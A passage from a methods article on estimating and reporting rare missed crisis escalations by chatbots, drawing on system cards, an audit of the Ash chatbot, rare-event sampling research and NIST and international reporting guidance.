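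This makes the fall from 94% for Mythos Preview in April to 54% for Mythos 5 in September hard to interpret. Chance can't explain a 40-point drop. The models may have got worse, and Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 mentions "some regressions" in responses about suicide and self-harm. The test may also have become harder. Without a score for Mythos Preview in the September card, nobody outside the company can tell how much each contributed.

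In the multi-turn tests described in Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a conversation counts as appropriate only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. Policy experts write a specification of a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 plays that user. Two models given the same specification can therefore receive different messages, which weakens the pairing that McNemar's test relies on.

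The card states that a new test on influence operations uses 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, but it gives no such count for suicide and self-harm. If the 50 conversations came from five scenarios, with ten from each, they would contain much less information than the printed margins imply. The narrower margins for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 without a system prompt are consistent with about 100 conversations. Anthropic pools results with and without extended reasoning when users can choose either, so the 100 conversations may come from running the same 50 scenarios in both modes. In that case, even ±9% is too narrow for a claim about new scenarios.

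Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 60% and Mythos 5 scored 54%. With 50 conversations each, the p-value for this difference is 0.69, and Anthropic calls their overall performance in this area comparable. Fable 5's score of 58% helps show how much scores vary by chance. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as the same underlying model with different safeguards, and the September tests left out the extra safeguards used in production. Since these apparently identical models differed by four points, a six-point gain for a new model is weak evidence of progress.

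On claude.ai, Fable 5 scored 100% and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 94%. This is close to the comparison between versions A and B. With 50 conversations each, the scores correspond to zero and three inappropriate responses, and Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.24. The card gives no margin of error for the 100%, presumably because the normal interval has zero width at that score. The exact upper bound on Fable 5's rate of inappropriate responses would be 5.8%.

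The effect of the system prompt is much clearer. Fable 5.1's rate of appropriate responses rose from 60% to 94% with the prompt. In 50 conversations per condition, that would be 20 inappropriate responses without the prompt and three with it (p < 0.001). Fifty conversations per condition are enough to detect a change this large from a 60% baseline, but they give 80% power only for improvements of about 25 points or more.

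Later in September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described its mental health results as comparable to Opus 5's. In a test with 50 conversations per model, "comparable" could include scores as far apart as 56% and 74%, which would not differ significantly. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, so the September figures no longer describe the company's newest models.

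None of these scores can be turned into a missed-escalation rate. According to the post on user wellbeing, the multi-turn tests check behaviors such as whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids refusing too much or revealing too much. A model can fail on any of these and still send the person to a crisis line. In the September review, experts found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes implied that self-harm works as a way of coping, but those replies consistently also discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support. The 40% of conversations in which Mythos 5.1 responded inappropriately may therefore include few or many missed escalations, which would have to be counted separately.

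## Can a rate too low for the test set be measured another way?

To claim a missed-escalation rate below 0.1%, a developer needs almost 3,000 escalation-required conversations without a miss. Few developers will write that many. Other sources of evidence include records of real use, sampling methods that make rare failures happen more often, and the results of earlier versions. All of these depend on assumptions that a confidence interval doesn't account for.

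### Test rates and deployment rates

Version B's interval of 1.4% to 16.5% accounts only for sampling error, and it applies only to conversations like the 40 in the test. If the developer chose mostly hard cases for the test, the rate among real users is probably lower. A larger test of hard cases would narrow the interval but still wouldn't estimate the rate among real users.

The usual correction is to reweight groups of conversations, called strata, by how common they are in real use. Suppose that in 20 of the 40 conversations the person mentions suicide openly, and in the other 20 the person only hints at it, as the father does with his letter. Version B escalates in all the open conversations and misses two of the hinted ones, or 10%. If 90% of real crises are open and 10% are hinted, the reweighted rate is

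0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 10% = 1%

The estimate drops from 5% to 1%, but the upper bound rises from 14.9% to 18.3% because only 20 conversations now represent nine-tenths of real crises. A simple, cautious way to calculate the bound is to allow a 2.5% chance of error in each stratum, which gives exact upper limits of 16.8% for 0/20 and 31.7% for 2/20, and then take their weighted average. To lower the bound, the developer should run more of the open conversations, though this might seem like a waste of time because they are easy. Another 100 without a miss would lower it to 5.9%.

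If nobody knows the real frequencies, the reweighted estimate could be anything from 0% to 10%. The developer can report the two strata separately or give a range. For example, if hinted crises make up between 10% and 40% of the total, the estimate is between 1% and 4%. The higher of the two strata's 95% upper bounds, here 28.3%, holds for every mix.

Reweighting corrects the mix of conversations, but it still assumes that scripted hints are about as hard to recognise as real ones. The frequency of hinted crises, the group with the most misses, is also the hardest to estimate, because a program that counts crises in chat records may overlook them too.

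### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

A developer with a product already in use can look for failures in its users' conversations. *Beyond Simulations* did this with 20,000 Ash conversations, all from users who had agreed to share their data. The paper also reran published safety tests on Ash.

Ash has two layers of protection. The chatbot can refer a user to a crisis line, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources when it confirms a risk. The audit counted a failure if neither layer gave the user crisis resources.

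A language model acting as a judge read every conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Two clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. The researchers changed the rule for a flag between the two batches:

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge's runs needed for a flag | at least 1 of 4 | at least 3 of 4 |
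| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also detected by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| No crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

In every conversation where the psychologists found a suicide risk, the user got crisis resources. The three failures all involved self-harm. In one, the user's last message was just the letters "SH". In another, Ash urged the user to contact someone and the user promised to, but Ash gave no hotline. In the third, Ash calmed the user's urge to self-harm without mentioning outside help, and the user later left a grateful comment.

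The researchers prefer to call these edge cases. Under a scoring rule that accepts any referral to another person, the case with the promise would not be a missed escalation, and the count would be two.

The zero in December is not evidence that Ash improved. Under the stricter rule, psychologists received only the conversations the judge was most confident about, where the danger was probably most obvious and Ash was most likely to detect it. Even ignoring the rule change, Fisher's test comparing 3/45 with 0/35 gives a p-value of 0.25.

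The audit reports the three failures as 0.015% of all conversations and as 0.38% of the conversations that the judge flagged. Neither is a missed-escalation rate. Most of the 20,000 conversations had nothing to escalate, and the 800 flags include many false ones. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the conversations they read, and removing those leaves 536. The table gives Wilson intervals for each choice:

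| Denominator | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 conversations | 0.015% | 0.005% to 0.044% |
| 800 flagged by the judge | 0.38% | 0.13% to 1.1% |
| 536 left after removing confirmed false flags | 0.56% | 0.19% to 1.6% |
| 80 with a risk confirmed by psychologists | 3.8% | 1.3% to 10.5% |

The 0.56% comes closest to a missed-escalation rate for the whole system, although nobody checked whether the 456 conversations that the classifier detected were real crises. The 3.8% estimates how often the chatbot fails when the classifier has already failed, and it is much higher than the rate for the two layers together.

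All four intervals leave out the largest source of uncertainty, the 19,200 conversations that the judge did not flag. The psychologists read none of them, so the count excludes any failures among them. The sample therefore contains at least three failures, and 0.015% is a lower bound on their share of all conversations. The researchers state this clearly in their results, but the discussion also gives Ash a false-negative rate of "0/20,000 (0%)" for suicide risk, which the audit cannot establish.

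The judge, the classifier and the chatbot, Ash, could all miss the same kind of message, so hidden failures are plausible. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and the strength of the urge. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier missed the message, but Ash interpreted the code correctly and gave crisis resources. If Ash and the judge had also missed it, nobody would have found the conversation.

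A random sample of the unflagged conversations would have been of limited help. If the psychologists had read 300 and found no failures, there could still have been about 190 among the 19,200. To rule out more than three hidden failures, they would have had to read over 10,000 conversations.

The researchers contrast Ash's low failure rate in real use with its higher rates on published tests. Harder prompts may explain some of the gap, but the tests also ran the chatbot without its classifier and counted different failures, such as direct answers to questions about suicide methods. The audit didn't measure over-escalation.

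Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. The company's researchers helped choose the flagging rules and define a failure, so an independent audit would be more convincing. Their involvement doesn't make the counts wrong, and outsiders can recalculate the rates from the counts published at every step.

### Importance sampling

Reading or running thousands of conversations to find a handful of failures wastes most of the effort. Importance sampling deliberately makes failures more common in the sample, then corrects the estimated rate to account for this.

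Suppose that in 99% of runs a chatbot responds to the father's request by first asking how he is, and that it always escalates afterwards. In the other 1% it goes straight to editing the letter, and half of those runs end in a missed escalation. The true miss rate is therefore 0.5%. A test of 200 ordinary runs would contain one miss on average, and the standard error of the estimated miss rate would be 0.5 percentage points, as large as the rate itself.

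The tester now forces the chatbot to start by editing in half of the runs. About 100 of 200 runs start that way, and about 50 end in a miss. Because the tester made this opening 50 times as common, each miss counts as only one-fiftieth of a miss:

(50 × 1/50) / 200 = 0.5%

The estimate is right on average, and its standard error is 0.06 points. Ordinary sampling would need about 13,000 runs to match that standard error.

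The method can fail badly when the tester is wrong about where the misses come from. Suppose the caring opening also leads to a miss once in 500 runs, which raises the true rate to 0.7%. In 82% of tests, the 100 or so runs with that opening contain no miss, so the estimate stays near 0.5% and the tester has no warning that it is too low. When one does occur, it counts almost double, and the estimate jumps to about 1.5%.

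With a language model, the tester usually generates the replies with another model that fails more often. Each reply's weight is the probability that the original model would have written it, divided by the probability that the other model would have. When replies are hundreds of words long, these weights can become extremely uneven, so a few replies may determine the whole estimate.

### Splitting and weighted ensembles

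Splitting leaves the system as it is and spends more runs on conversations that are already going wrong. It relies on the fact that a small probability is the product of larger ones. Suppose the chatbot fails to ask about suicide by turn 5 in 10% of runs. In 10% of those it still hasn't asked by turn 10, and 10% of what remains ends at turn 15 with no escalation. The miss rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1%

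The tester can estimate each factor separately:

1. Run 100 conversations to turn 5 and keep the ten in which the chatbot has not asked.
2. Make ten copies of each, run all 100 copies to turn 10, and again keep the ten that are still going wrong.
3. Copy those ten times each and run them to the end. About ten end in a miss.

This takes as much computing as 100 complete conversations. If all surviving conversations at each stage are equally likely to end badly, the standard error is about half the true rate. With 100 ordinary runs, the standard error would be three times the true rate, and nine out of ten such tests would contain no misses.

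Copies of a conversation share a beginning, so they are not independent, and ten copies of one odd conversation can distort the estimate. The tester also needs an early sign of trouble to choose which conversations to copy, and there is no such sign if a conversation looks fine until the chatbot fails at the very end.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a relative of splitting that physicists developed to simulate molecules. Their program keeps a fixed number of half-written replies, with weights that add up to 1. At regular checkpoints, it groups the replies by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. It then copies some replies and drops others so that every group has about the same number, and divides each group's total weight equally among its replies. Once the replies are finished, the estimated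 probability is the total weight of those that contain the event.

Because each group keeps its total weight, the estimate is right on average however the program forms the groups. A poor grouping rule only makes the estimate noisier. Liu and colleagues got their best results when they grouped early replies by the model's internal activations and later ones by a classifier's score for the text so far.

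### How accurate are these methods on language models?

Liu and colleagues first estimated the probability that TinyStories-33M, a very small model that writes children's stories, would turn a given opening into a toxic story. For one opening, the estimate from about a million ordinary samples was 1.24 in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, one of their best settings gave an average estimate of 1.29 in 100,000, which is 4% higher.

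A single run was much less reliable, with a standard deviation between runs of 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the probability being estimated. By the paper's measure, this setting matched ordinary sampling with about 2.2 times as many samples, while grouping by the classifier's score alone did worse than ordinary sampling. The 4% error is partly luck, because the average over all the runs has a standard error of roughly a quarter of the estimate and the reference figure comes from only 13 toxic stories.

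They also ran Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, on requests for harmful content, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs:

| Type of request | Reference rate | Weighted ensemble (± spread between runs) | Standard error of ordinary sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 2.23% ± 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Hate or harassment | 3.79% | 3.19% ± 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.31% ± 0.07 | 0.16 |

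The last column shows what the binomial formula gives for 1,024 ordinary samples. The weighted ensemble beat two competing methods on all three types of request, but ordinary sampling should have been about as precise for the two more common failures. The ensemble seems to help mainly when the rate is well below 1%, though five runs are too few to be sure.

Weighted ensembles also give more accurate estimates when the scoring rule changes after a run. Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for calling a story toxic after a run and reused the same samples. Under the loosest definition, the competing methods were off by about 60%, and the weighted ensembles by 1% to 14%. Importance sampling aimed at the old definition rarely produces failures that count only under the new one.

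Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, ask how to compare estimators in the first place. A common measure of error uses the logarithm of the estimate, and it becomes infinite when a method returns zero. They propose a measure that stays finite. For a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, the penalty is

∫ (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

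The small constant *ε* prevents infinite penalties, and *α* sets the penalty for guessing too low relative to guessing too high. At *α* = 1.5, the two errors receive about the same penalty. At *α* = 2, estimating a tenth of the true rate receives nearly five times the penalty of estimating ten times the true rate.

They tested four methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a random input makes the model produce a particular next token, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. An older method that recombines the model's internal activations gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest events. Their own method, which applies splitting to the activations, was closer to the truth on average, but its estimates were more scattered.

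The best method depended on *α*. With equal penalties, splitting was best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. With a much heavier penalty for underestimates, the method that overestimates beat splitting. A developer choosing an estimator for a crisis feature should therefore first decide how much worse it is to understate the danger than to overstate it. Parulekar and Liu don't treat any of these estimates as a guarantee, and they did not test natural prompts or failures that develop over several steps.

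### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Another approach measures failures in a model where they are common and extrapolates to the one where they are rare. In the post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri used Qwen 3 4B and a copy modified to remove its tendency to refuse. Both models assign a score to every possible next token, and the method generates text from a weighted average of the two scores. A weight of 1 gives the original model, and 0 gives the modified copy.

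They found that once the rate of compliance with a harmful request is below 50%, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as the weight rises towards 1. For instance, if a blend complied in 10% of runs at a weight of 0.7, 1% at 0.8 and 0.1% at 0.9, the tester could extend the line to predict a rate of 0.01% for the original model (a weight of 1) without having to observe an event that rare.

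The headline figure of 30 times fewer runs measures how well extrapolation ranks prompts, not how accurate that prediction is. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful prompts that the model had not complied with in 100 runs and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000 runs. They then checked how well each method ranked the prompts with a compliant answer above those without one. Extrapolation did as well as ordinary sampling with up to 30 times as many runs. A method could rank prompts this well even if all its estimated rates were ten times too low.

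The grouping also depends on how accurately a language model judged the answers. If it wrongly marked one refusal in 100,000 as compliance, a prompt that never produced a compliant answer would still have a 63% chance of being put in the wrong group. Grading errors matter far more here than in a test of 40 conversations.

Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an observation about these models and may not hold elsewhere. They suggest that the method could cover whole multi-turn tests, which would include tests for missed escalations, but they haven't tried this. A developer who tries it should check the line on failures common enough to count directly, and treat the result as a forecast, because the scatter of the points around the line doesn't show whether the line bends beyond the last point.

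### Rare replies and rare situations

Most of these sampling methods measure how often the system fails on a known prompt. Like repeated runs of one conversation, they can measure occasional failures on that prompt, but they can't find a rare kind of crisis in which the system always fails. Parulekar and Liu vary the input, but they use strings of independently drawn tokens, not messages from users.

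Suppose a system misses one escalation in 100,000 in ordinary crises, but always misses when someone asks for help with a farewell letter. If one crisis in 500 involves such a request, the overall miss rate is about 0.2%, and almost all of it comes from these requests. A weighted ensemble could measure the 1-in-100,000 rate well. But 40 conversations drawn at random from real crises would have only an 8% chance of including a farewell letter request, and if they included none, the developer would believe the system was about 200 times safer than it is.

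Liu and colleagues describe a separate line of work on this problem, including *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025). The paper estimates the risk of each prompt in a set, then uses the spread of those risks to predict the highest risk in a much larger set. The prediction still depends on the first set being a fair sample of what users will write.

### Bounds over a defined pool of conversations

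Hand-written tests usually lack a larger pool of conversations to sample from. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) starts by defining one. Its framework, C3LLM, tests whether a series of questions leads a model to give dangerous information.

The researchers collected 100 related questions for each of 68 scenarios and linked those with similar meanings. They also wrote four rules for choosing a conversation at random. One rule picks questions independently of their links, two follow the links from question to question, and the fourth adapts to whether the model refused the last question. Each rule gives every possible conversation a definite probability. The tester draws 50 independent conversations using one rule, a language model judges the answers, and the Clopper–Pearson formula gives a 95% interval for the failure rate under that rule.

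The interval is valid however large the pool is. With 100 questions and five turns there can be up to ten billion conversations, but a random sample of 50 supports the same claim as it would for a pool of 10,000. The lowest interval in the main results, 0% to 7.1%, is the formula's result for 0/50. C3LLM therefore doesn't reduce the sample sizes needed to measure low rates.

Each model also has 272 intervals, one for each combination of the four rules and 68 scenarios, and at the 95% level up to 14 of them could be expected to exclude the true rate.

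A developer could use the same design for missed escalations by listing kinds of crisis, ways of revealing them and points in the conversation at which they emerge, then combining these at random. Unlike a hand-picked set, such a test would have a well-defined true rate for the conversations this method generates. That rate would apply to users only if the method produced the conversations they have. Calling the result "certified" may lead readers to forget that condition.

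### Borrowing results from an earlier version

Most new versions of a chatbot follow one that already has test results. An analyst can use those results to build an informative prior for the new version.

Suppose version A's predecessor missed two of 200 similar escalations. Adding these results to a uniform prior gives a beta distribution with *a* = 3 and *b* = 199. After version A's 0/40, the 95% upper limit is 2.6%, compared with 7.0% from the uniform prior without the old results. The 2.6% limit depends mostly on the old results, which make up five-sixths of the data.

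This assumes that the two versions have the same miss rate and that the old test used the same kinds of conversation, the same scoring rule and an equally strict grader. If an update had raised the miss rate from 1% to 3%, version A would still score 0/40 in 30% of tests. The upper limit of 2.6% would be too low in all of those, whereas a 95% limit should be too low in at most 5% of tests.

The analyst can discount the old results instead. If each old conversation counts as a quarter of a new one, the limit is 4.2%. The analyst can also mix two priors, such as a 50% chance that version A is like its predecessor and a 50% chance that the old results are irrelevant. After version A misses none of 40, the probability that the versions are alike rises to 96%, and the limit is 2.7%. If it had missed four of 40, that probability would have fallen to 20%, and the old results would have had much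 less influence.

A mixed prior therefore protects against a large rise in the miss rate, which even a small test will usually reveal, but offers little protection against a moderate one, such as the rise from 1% to 3%. The analyst has to justify the 25% discount or the 50% chance with evidence from outside the test, such as how much previous updates changed the miss rate.

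## How should a missed-escalation result be reported?

A product page could describe version A as having "0% missed escalations" and version B as "95% safe". Both figures come directly from the test, but they would mislead most readers. A careful report needs several more sentences, each to prevent a particular mistake.

### The minimum report

| What to report | What readers may wrongly conclude without it |
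|---|---|
| Counts before percentages: 2 of 40, then 5% | 5% from 40 conversations is as reliable as 5% from 4,000 |
| The denominator: conversations that require escalation, by labels fixed in advance | Version B's rate is 1.7%, because someone divided by all 120 |
| The interval, with its method and level | Version B's interval ends at 11.8%, when every method except the normal approximation and the bootstrap puts the end above 15% |
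| A one-sided upper bound, for any safety claim | A system with no misses in the test never misses |
| The number of scenarios, and of runs per conversation | 400 runs of 40 conversations are 400 independent results |
| Unusable outputs, counted as misses where escalation was required | A system that often returns nothing is safe |
| Who or what graded, and the grader's known errors | Every verdict is correct |
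| Over-escalations, out of the conversations that did not require escalation | A system that sends everyone to a crisis line is perfect |
| Counts for each subgroup | A clean overall result covers overdoses, even if only three conversations involved one |
| What the testers fixed before the test | A claim chosen after seeing the results is as strong as one chosen before |

If there is room for only one of these, it should be the counts, because a reader can calculate any interval from 2/40 but not from "5%" alone. Error bars without counts are not much better, as Anthropic's scores for suicide and self-harm showed. An interval is also not much better if the report doesn't name the method. Arawjo points out that LLM Comparator, a tool for viewing two models' outputs side by side, displays 95% intervals but doesn't explain how it computes them. For rare failures, a reader needs to know whether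 the intervals use the normal approximation.

The report should also identify what the developer tested, including the model version, the settings, the system prompt and whether any separate safeguards were on. Without these details, a rate could describe a product that nobody uses, as Claude Fable 5.1's scores with and without a system prompt showed. Cortico Health Technologies prints a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, for its set of cases and for each model's answers. Anyone with the files can then check that they are the ones used for the published rates.

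The last row of the table is easy to satisfy. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes, recommends preregistration, which it defines as testers writing and approving both the experiments and the draft reports of results before they start work with the model. For a crisis test, the developer can write the whole results paragraph in advance, with blanks for the counts, so that any later change to the denominator would be visible as an edit to the text.

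### Rewriting the two headlines

"0% missed escalations" invites the reader to think that version A never misses. The data support this instead:

> Version A escalated in all 40 test conversations that required it. At 95% confidence, it misses no more than 7.2% of escalations in conversations like these.

The words "conversations like these" are needed because the bound doesn't apply to people who write differently from the test's authors. If the 40 conversations were variants of only eight scenarios, the cautious bound would be 31.2%.

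Marketing staff will probably want to cut the second sentence, which gives the bound. The first sentence alone is still far better than "0%" because it shows how small the test was, but it isn't a safety claim without the bound.

"95% safe" has more problems. Safety covers much more than escalation, including harmful advice that the test never looked for. The 95% is 38/40, but a reader could take it for the share of users who are safe, or even for a confidence level. Success rates also make large differences look small. A system that is "95% safe" sounds about as good as one that is "99% safe", but it misses five times as many people. A better version is:

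> Version B missed 2 of the 40 escalations in the test (5%). The 95% Wilson interval for its missed-escalation rate in conversations like these is 1.4% to 16.5%.

If the developer planned to make a safety claim, the second sentence should give the one-sided bound instead: at 95% confidence, version B misses no more than 14.9% of escalations.

### A full paragraph and a table row

Suppose that each of the 120 conversations has its own scenario, and that version B over-escalated in six of the 80 that did not require escalation. With a few more invented details, a complete report could read:

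> The testers ran version B, with its production settings and system prompt, once on each of 120 conversations. Before the test, clinicians wrote the conversations, each around a different scenario, and labelled 40 as requiring escalation. Version B missed 2 of the 40 (5%; 95% Wilson interval 1.4% to 16.5%). The one-sided exact 95% upper bound on its missed-escalation rate is 14.9%. Both misses were among the 20 conversations in which the person only hinted at suicide. Version B missed none of the 20 in which the person mentioned suicide openly. It over-escalated in 6 of the other 80 conversations (7.5%; 95% Wilson interval 3.5% to 15.4%). No output was blank or unreadable. Two clinicians independently graded every conversation, and a third decided the 3 on which they disagreed. The testers chose the sample size, scoring rule and interval methods in advance and set no pass mark. Rates among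 real users may differ.

The paragraph gives both an interval and a bound, which is fine if the testers planned to report both. A summary table has room for much less:

| Version | Missed escalations | 95% upper bound (one-sided, exact) | Over-escalations | Crisis scenarios (runs of each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0/40 | 7.2% | 12/80 | 40 (1) |
| B | 2/40 | 14.9% | 6/80 | 40 (1) |

Over-escalations belong in the same row, as the invented 12/80 for version A shows. Version A missed nobody, but it sent twice as many people to crisis help they didn't need. That difference could also be chance, since Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.2.

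### When to give only counts

Some results from small test sets are better reported as counts, without a percentage. One miss in five conversations is 20%, and a sixth conversation with a successful escalation would lower that to 17%. Readers tend to remember the percentage and forget how few conversations it came from.

Arawjo's evalstats package prints no statistics for tests with fewer than 15 items. He needed some cutoff, and his simulations suggested that at about this size it is hardest to limit false findings without losing the power to detect real differences. Fifteen also seems a sensible minimum for reporting a percentage, because a single miss in 15 conversations moves the rate by almost seven percentage points. The exact upper bound remains valid for smaller tests, so developers can still report it. With no misses in five conversations, that bound is 45%, so the true rate could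 still be high.

A percentage can also mislead in larger tests:

- If the testers searched for failures, the number of misses depends on how well they searched. The report should list what they found and how many attempts they made.
- If hundreds of runs come from a handful of scenarios, the report should give the count for each scenario.
- If the graders dispute about as many conversations as they agree are misses, a single rate hides the dispute. With two confirmed misses and three disputed ones, the report should give "2 to 5 of 40".
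- If the testers kept adding conversations until the result looked good, the usual bound is wrong. They should give the counts and explain when they stopped.

In all of these cases, a short description of each miss is more useful than a rate. It should cover what the person wrote, by when the system should have escalated, and what the system did instead. The audit of 20,000 Ash conversations described its three failures this way. Knowing that the chatbot failed to respond to a message containing only "SH" helps an engineer more than knowing the failure rate was 0.015%.

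Ranking models takes even more data than estimating their rates. Cortico Health Technologies' January table ranks eleven models by the share of 250 cases they passed on safety. GPT-OSS-120B and a DeepSeek model are seventh and eighth, although both passed 213 cases. GPT-5 mini is ninth with 212, and a difference of one case can't be significant in any paired test.

Even first place is uncertain. GPT-5.2 passed 244 cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 239. With these totals, the evidence for GPT-5.2 would be strongest if Haiku failed every case GPT-5.2 failed, plus five more. McNemar's test would still give a p-value of 0.06, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

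When a test can't distinguish between systems, the report should list them alphabetically or in groups. Arawjo's package sorts systems into bands and marks systems that share a band as statistical ties. Versions A and B would share a band for missed escalations.

### Is one severe miss enough?

Some people would object that the interval doesn't matter when a chatbot has polished a father's farewell letter to his daughter, because the developer should fix the chatbot today whether the true missed-escalation rate is 1.4% or 16.5%.

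One confirmed miss is enough reason to start a fix, because it proves that the system can fail in this way. The confidence interval only helps estimate how often the failure happens. Waiting for a larger sample would leave people exposed to a known failure, and the developer can usually start on a repair with little effort. A person should confirm the miss first, in case it was flagged by mistake.

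The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives this view some support. It advises testers to match the statistic to the purpose of the test, for example by using "worst-case statistics for risk assessment" and average accuracy for typical performance. The choice can change the result enormously when testers run each conversation several times. Suppose a system goes through 40 conversations ten times each, and in three of them it misses the escalation in one run out of ten. The same data then give three different rates:

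| How the testers combine the ten runs | Result |
|---|---|
| Count every run | 3/400 (0.75%) |
| Take the majority verdict for each conversation | 0/40 (0%) |
| Count a conversation as missed if any run missed | 3/40 (7.5%) |

The majority verdict leaves out all three failures. The any-run count includes them, but it rises with the number of runs, so it can't be interpreted unless that number is also reported. Users would encounter failures at a rate closer to the 0.75% than to the any-run figure.

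The argument from a single miss is much weaker as a release rule. Suppose a regulator blocks any system that misses even one escalation in testing. A system with a true miss rate of 0.5% has an 18% chance of being blocked after 40 conversations and a 95% chance after 598. The rule would give developers a strong reason to test as little as possible, and would also push them towards systems that escalate almost everyone.

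The developer should describe every severe miss in the report and act on it, even if the test is small, but should base claims about rates and rankings on the counts.

### What official bodies ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two relevant documents. It released NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models, as an initial public draft on 30 January 2026. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. The comment period closed on 31 March, and the International Network's July guidance still linked to the January draft.

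According to Arawjo, the NIST draft calls for testers to quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals. The draft "focuses on using these evaluations to measure model capabilities", according to its introduction, which researchers at Princeton quote in a comment to NIST. The introduction adds that many of the practices also apply to other behaviour. The difference between capability and other behaviour matters for escalation because Version B can clearly direct people to help, having done so 38 times, and the developer wants to know how reliably it does.

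NIST AI 800-3, a report on statistical models for AI tests, followed on 19 February 2026. Its main distinction, summarised in NIST's *New Report*, is between accuracy on a benchmark's own questions and accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to the missed-escalation rate on the developer's own scenarios and the rate on new ones. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population. It wants testers to state which accuracy they are estimating and to disclose their assumptions.

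NIST demonstrates a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that can estimate how difficult each question is and how able each model is. In NIST's tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks, it often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. It would be of little use to version A's developer, because 40 successes give no information about which conversations are harder. Arawjo notes that a 2026 conference paper with the same title as the NIST report acknowledges that very small benchmarks limit the usefulness of any frequentist method (one based on repeated sampling, such as a confidence interval).

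The Canadian AI Safety Institute published *What Information Should AI Evaluators Share?* in 2026. Arawjo describes it as a proposed guideline that calls for 95% confidence intervals and for "error mitigation" when a language model does the grading. He complains that neither this guideline nor the NIST draft recommends methods for small tests or for scores from language-model graders. A developer who uses a language model to grade 40 conversations needs both kinds of method.

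The International Network's members are institutes from the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK and Canada. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the July 2026 guidance as the network's first best practice document. The guidance recommends four practices that are all good for a crisis test: preregistration, power analysis to choose the number of test items, checks of automated graders against human judgments on a representative sample, and full records of the model's outputs and the grader's verdicts.

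But the guidance does not cover how to build a test, interpret results, or measure a system's propensity to respond in a certain way. It also accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals without specifying a method, so a developer who reported version A's rate as 0% with a standard error of 0% would technically comply.

The network's suggested split of test items also works poorly for small tests. For testers who adjust prompts or settings as they go, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning and keeping 20% to 30% for the final result. With 40 crisis conversations, that leaves eight to 12 for the final result. If the system missed none of them, the upper bound on the missed-escalation rate would be 31% with eight conversations and 22% with 12. The network calls this split a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of items usually matters more. A developer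 who plans to tune a system prompt on crisis conversations should write a separate tuning set and keep all 40 for the final test.

Guidance for crisis tests does not seem to be NIST's immediate priority. On 24 November, NIST released a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for comments by 22 February. The draft is about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves people's ability to carry out a task.

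### How common is good reporting?

Only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics, according to earlier research that Arawjo cites. Even those papers may use unsuitable methods, such as a normal interval for a rate near zero. The figure covers benchmark papers in general, so the share could be higher or lower for companies' crisis tests.

Testing software contributes to the problem. Arawjo found that almost no tools for small AI tests quantify uncertainty, and he names two widely available products, promptfoo and Weights & Biases Weave, that didn't when he wrote the paper. He also criticizes his own earlier tool, ChainForge, because its bar charts lack error bars, which he admits makes overconfident decisions more likely.

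Testers who use these tools have to add the uncertainty themselves. The spreadsheet formula for the upper end of the exact interval also gives the one-sided bound if 0.95 replaces 0.975.
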